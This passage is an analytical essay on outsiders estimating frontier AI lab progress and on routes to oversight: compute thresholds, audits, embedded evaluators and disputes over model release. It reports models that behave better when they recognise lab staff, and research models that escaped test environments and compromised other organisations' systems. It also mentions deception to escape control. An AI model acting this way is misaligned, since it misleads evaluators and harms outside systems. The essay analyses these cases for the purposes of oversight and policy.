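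An outsider who is always 2.5 months behind is missing about 3 points of progress at a rate of 14 points a year, and 5.5 points at the fastest rate in the table. As progress speeds up, what outsiders have not yet seen will become more important, even if labs release their models as promptly as before.

### Whether the lead will grow

Shlegeris expected the insiders' advantage to shrink at first, because competition was forcing companies to release models sooner. He thought it might grow again if one company pulled ahead with AI that sped up its research. A company confident of its lead could release less, and fewer rumours might get out. By November 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, which suggests that the gap in capability had already widened. This could have happened without the companies holding models back for longer,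 because a lab that improves its models twice as fast builds a larger lead in the same number of months.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from frontier labs, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about models able to do AI research, ten expected labs to keep them internal, four expected public release and six thought it would depend on the circumstances. The sample is small and not representative, since only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part and many came through the interviewers' own contacts.

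The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a released model would help competitors. In ten, researchers said that a lab needs its limited chips for research. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries, so selling that computing to customers could be a poor use of it. Six mentioned security, including the risk that rivals would train their own models on the outputs.

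Money was also the most common argument for release, raised in ten interviews. Labs need revenue to pay for their chips, and a startup founder argued that they must keep showing investors growth to raise another $20 billion every year. Seven participants thought governments might stop companies from keeping such models to themselves. Others expected insiders to leak, or companies to boast about what they had built.

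The financial argument is strong, but it shows only that labs have to sell something. One participant expected a lab to train a large model, keep it internal, and sell smaller models trained on its outputs. The lab could earn revenue this way without giving competitors access to its best system. Field and colleagues also found that some participants expected companies to differ, since Meta, for example, had been much more open than OpenAI.

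This arrangement would make outside estimates considerably harder. However accurately customers measured the smaller model, its scores would set only a rough lower limit on what the larger one could do. To learn how fast the larger models were improving, outsiders would need the internal scores and the dates when employees began using each model, as METR had at Anthropic.

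## What outside reconstruction is worth for oversight and public debate

Few of the people who make rules for frontier labs have seen internal data like METR's. Outside reconstruction has, to some extent, informed them, tested what companies say, let lawmakers base rules on quantities such as training compute, and shown when a secret is no longer worth keeping. It works much better for models on sale than for what happens inside a lab.

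### What officials can learn

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, the harm may come first. Outside estimates can shorten the wait. For example, open-weight models trail closed ones by four to ten months, and an official can start from that lag to estimate how soon anyone will be able to download a model with some dangerous ability. But the lag is measured from the day the closed model goes on sale. Acharya and Delaney point out that abilities such as hacking and designing biological weapons appear first in internal models, where the public, policymakers and outside auditors can't see them. An official who relies on public tests will therefore learn when an ability is about to spread, but not when a lab first had it.

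Public information also omits much of what an official would need to interpret a test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that such information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation, shows whether the result applies more widely, or reveals whether anyone softened or withheld bad findings.

### Checking what companies say

Outsiders can check a company's statements about things they can use or inspect. They can rerun a benchmark on a released model, as they could run the Lean proof for 3-SAT. They are much less likely to notice what a company has left out. Dario Amodei conceded this in September 2026 when he wrote that Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

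Outsiders have one advantage over official evaluators because they can test a model as ordinary customers. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, while newer ones did not. An evaluator whom the model recognises may therefore see better behaviour than the public gets, as regulators did when they tested Volkswagens in the laboratory.

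### Rules based on quantities

The EU's AI Act treats a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk by default, so its developer must notify the authorities, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and reserves its main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026. Developers know how much compute they used, so officials don't need outside estimates to apply these rules to an honest company. Estimates can help lawmakers set the thresholds and help officials spot a company that failed to report a model.

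The table compares some of Epoch AI's estimates with the two thresholds. The models predate SB 53, so the last column is only an illustration.

| Model and basis of estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | EU line (10²⁵) | California line (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, benchmark scores | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| GPT-4.5, benchmark scores | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| GPT-4.5, hardware | 9 × 10²⁵ to 7 × 10²⁶ | Above | Probably above |
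| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |

The average error that Epoch AI found in its benchmark-based estimates would not move any of these models across the European threshold, but it could move GPT-4.5 across the Californian one. Many models are too close to a threshold to classify with confidence. In Epoch AI's mid-2025 count of models above or possibly above the European threshold, two in five were uncertain. Estimates that uncertain can justify asking a company a question but not fining it.

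Thresholds on training runs also miss most of the compute labs use for research. The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, favours capping the compute a company uses for AI research and development. Outsiders can roughly estimate a company's total computing power, but they can't see how it divides that power between research and serving customers, so enforcing such a cap would require inspectors.

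### Secrets that others will find anyway

A company gains little by hiding what its rivals already know, but its secrecy still keeps the information from the public. Rediscovery is good evidence that rivals know a secret. But a delay can be valuable even if others are certain to find the secret eventually. The public took sixteen years to catch up with IBM on differential cryptanalysis, and within a year or two organisations could replace a weak cipher in many of the systems that use it.

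The case for secrecy also depends on whom a lab is hiding a result from. The 3-SAT proofs suggest that a lab's closest rivals may soon find the same result, while people without similar models may not. A lab therefore has a weak case for hiding a mathematical result from those rivals, and a better one for hiding an attack on encryption from criminals who have only public models.

The same reasoning applies to what Anthropic redacted from METR's report. If other leading labs already knew how to speed up research in the same ways, the redactions deprived the public of evidence and protected very little. Outsiders can't tell whether they did, because those labs keep their methods private too.

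### Where reconstruction fails

Outside work often comes too late for the decision it should inform. *Beware delaying public deployment* says that Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on February 24, 2026, and still had not released it to the public four months later. Anthropic decided to use the model internally before most outsiders could have known there was anything to debate.

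Wrong guesses can also last a long time, because labs have no duty to correct them. When researchers tried to replicate o1 with tree search, OpenAI could have told them whether that was the right approach, but it had a commercial reason not to. It also has not said which of Epoch AI's two estimates for GPT-4.5 is closer. A company is probably quicker to correct errors that make it look bad than errors that make it look good, so the remaining errors may tend to make labs look better than they are.

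Outsiders also cannot show what a company knew, which can matter in court. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and endorses Amodei's view that AI companies should be liable for harm when they fail to exercise reasonable care. To judge how careful a company was, a court may need to know what its staff had found before the harm occurred. Outside research can help show what a careful company could have discovered. Publishing that research also makes it harder for companies to plead ignorance, as it did for those that kept using Dual EC after 2007.

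Internal incidents are the hardest for outsiders to reconstruct. The computer security researcher Thorsten Holz discusses this problem in *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science* in August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had just disclosed that their research models had escaped their testing environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the labs for reporting this, but argues that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened.

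He may slightly overstate the first point, because an organisation's own logs sometimes contain traces of a break-in. But those logs probably wouldn't show that the intruder was a model in a test, what instructions it had, or how it reasoned. Outsiders also depend on the lab to look, and Anthropic did not look until July.

### What publication can cost

A published reconstruction helps everyone who reads it, including competitors. DeepSeek's paper on R1 gave other companies a training method that OpenAI had tried to keep from them. The surveys of manufacturers suggest that well-funded rivals can usually work out such methods themselves, in which case publication mostly saves them time. It makes a bigger difference to small companies and universities. Whether that is harmful depends on whether one worries more about a few companies controlling AI or about too many groups being able to build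 it.

Dangerous methods are a harder case because publishing how to break a cipher or get round a model's safeguards also helps criminals. Defenders need the information too, but researchers can often tell them first and the public later, or publish only part of what they know. The team that measured GPT-3.5 Turbo's width, for instance, published the method but not the number, so competitors had to measure it themselves.

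Much of what overseers need, such as estimates of training compute or counts of safety incidents, is of little use to an attacker. The conflict between oversight and security is sharper for evidence about how AI speeds up research, as Anthropic's redactions showed.

Privileged access has its own risks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry tacit knowledge from one to another. Evaluators might also use their access to work out a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks as other industries do, with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and rooms where visitors read documents on site.

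### Ways of being told

Outside researchers can't reconstruct most internal matters, so the public also depends on laws and agreements that make companies disclose them. These requirements differ in what companies must disclose and in who can check it.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal models as well as released ones. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The company writes both the assessment and the summary, and the law exempts both from public records requests. But the law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers.

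Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. But to meet the law's definition, an incident must mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injures nobody during a cybersecurity test may therefore not count, so the law might not have required the disclosures that Holz discusses.

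The EU's code of practice asks companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models, but doesn't define this in practical terms. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can only question the model and read its answers. At the middle level, they also see some of its internal calculations, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. At the highest, they can inspect all its internals and retrain it to see what it might do without safeguards. Evaluators with less access are more likely to miss a dangerous ability. Time also affects how much they can find. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5.

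Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, including their internal models, security, use of compute and decision-making. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 matches the best current practice. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit a company at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

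The full audit report would go to the company's board and executives and sometimes to regulators, while the public might get a redacted version. Readers could at least learn from a stated level how much the auditors had been able to examine. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, so they might benefit from the proposal, but they also call for a separate body to oversee the auditors.

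In September, Amodei proposed a more continuous arrangement in which evaluators would work inside the company, with access like that of its own risk staff, and could publish what they found (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. Krywko reports that the company can redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but cannot remove a finding because it is unfavourable.

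Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong, because METR's report was informative despite its redactions, though readers had to take much of it on trust. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor, warned of "cultural capture", because evaluators who share an office and a social life with the staff may find it harder to criticise them.

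A court can force a company to hand over documents it would never publish, but the person asking usually has to explain why they need them first. Cen and colleagues call this a "Catch-22", because the explanation often depends on the information the company is withholding. They also found that many cases end in settlement or dismissal before trial, in which case the public may learn little.

| Route | What it can reveal | Who can check it |
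|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company's own summary of risks from internal use | The state receives it but doesn't test the models |
| EU code of practice | Risk reports and the results of outside evaluations | EU officials, and evaluators as far as their access allows |
| Third-party audit | Internal models, security, use of compute, decision-making | Auditors, to a depth that depends on the assurance level |
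| Embedded evaluators | Day-to-day practice and unreleased models | The evaluators; readers see only what the company doesn't redact |
| Subpoena | Existing documents, logs, code and testimony | Both sides' experts; the public if the court unseals the evidence |

### What the law requires

In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues found that most ways of managing AI risk were still voluntary, and this remained true of American federal policy in December. In September six companies signed a White House accord promising internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is not legally binding (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.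 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed creating an industry body to test models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht 2026) traces this idea to a July essay by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis.

The binding rules come from US states and the EU. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has requirements similar to California's. Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice, but the AI Act's duties apply either way. As adopted, the Act also lets EU officials demand documents and run their own evaluations of models, with enforcement powers starting in August 2026.

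Many of these duties take effect only when a company releases a model, so a lab can avoid that scrutiny by keeping its best model internal. SB 53, for instance, requires a public report on a new frontier model before deployment, but only a confidential summary about internal use. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that such rules could backfire, because they make release slower and more expensive without slowing work inside the lab.

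Amodei has asked for more. In June he called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On November 30 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an outline for federal legislation. It would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and every frontier lab would have to admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release. He also wants states to be able to pass stricter laws in most areas.

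### The dispute over release

The most disputed part of Amodei's outline is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. A lab that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future models. He suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

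Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much these measures would slow AI progress. A 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates this. The estimates are very uncertain, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the rule applies to every small improvement.

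In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues that a 14-day wait for each model generation is hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability. The waits would then add only 12 weeks in total.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, accepts the waiting period but wants the public to have access to the model during that time. He proposes that no company be allowed to use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. Labs could still take time to add safeguards before release, and could withhold a model permanently if they also kept it out of their research.

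Patel expects labs to release fewer models unless they are required to release them. Preparing a model for customers takes work that doesn't improve the next model, such as building safeguards and interfaces and dealing with lawyers. Companies may also fear that each release will provoke a backlash over jobs. If labs had to release models before using them for research, outsiders would have three months to find a model's problems before it could pass those problems on to its successor.

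The main objection is that some models may be too dangerous to release, because a determined user could trick one into helping with a biological weapon. Patel replies that a lab whose safeguards are that weak should not trust the model to build its successor either. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises the principle as taking the smaller risk before the larger one.

Patel is persuasive about models that behave badly on their own and monitoring systems that fail to notice, but less so about misuse. A public model is exposed to millions of strangers, some of them malicious, while an internal one works mostly for vetted employees. A model that is easy to trick could still work honestly for people who don't try to trick it. *Beware delaying public deployment*, which had already suggested releasing the most capable models before using them for research, concedes that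 holding a model back probably reduces misuse in the short term. It argues that the net effect over several years is less clear, because gradual releases also give defenders time to prepare.

A related objection is that release helps rivals, who could use the model for their own research or train on its outputs. The same essay calls this plausibly the biggest drawback. Patel would let the public version refuse to do advanced AI research. That would help, but rivals could still train on its outputs to copy its other abilities. Outsiders also couldn't test how good the model was at AI research, the ability the waiting period is meant to control, so evaluators with access to the unrestricted version would have to do it.

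Other security concerns apply whether or not the public can use a model. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues that labs should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets, because China could otherwise steal them. Selling access to a model doesn't give buyers its parameters, so his argument is mainly against building such systems before a lab can protect them.

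The proposals also differ in how easily they could be enforced from outside. Under Amodei's rule, outsiders would not know when training had finished or which model the staff were using. Patel's rule would give them a public starting date, but they would still need someone inside to confirm that the lab had waited.

### Telling auditors what to ask

Outside work can help people get access to private information. In the 2021 New Jersey case *State v. Pickett*, a defendant sought the source code of the DNA program TrueAllele. The defence pointed to a hidden flaw that auditors had found in FST, another program based on the same method, and the court granted access. The court also noted that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven published studies cited in its favour. In an earlier California case, where the defence had no such example, the court accepted published descriptions of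 TrueAllele as sufficient.

Auditors with access may still not know where to look. Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, and that auditors mainly need to talk to people. Outside analysts can suggest specific questions for auditors to ask. For example, given the debate over how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from extra compute, an auditor could ask how much compute went to experiments each month. When two estimates conflict, as with GPT-4.5, an auditor could ask which side of a legal threshold the model falls on.

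Auditors can often answer questions about a model without revealing secrets. They could say that it was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP without giving the exact figure, or that a published estimate was wrong by more than a factor of two. Analysts could then correct their methods and make better estimates for companies that hadn't let auditors in. OpenAI did something similar when it privately confirmed the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Labs have little commercial reason to offer such corrections, so regulators would probably have to require them as part of an audit.
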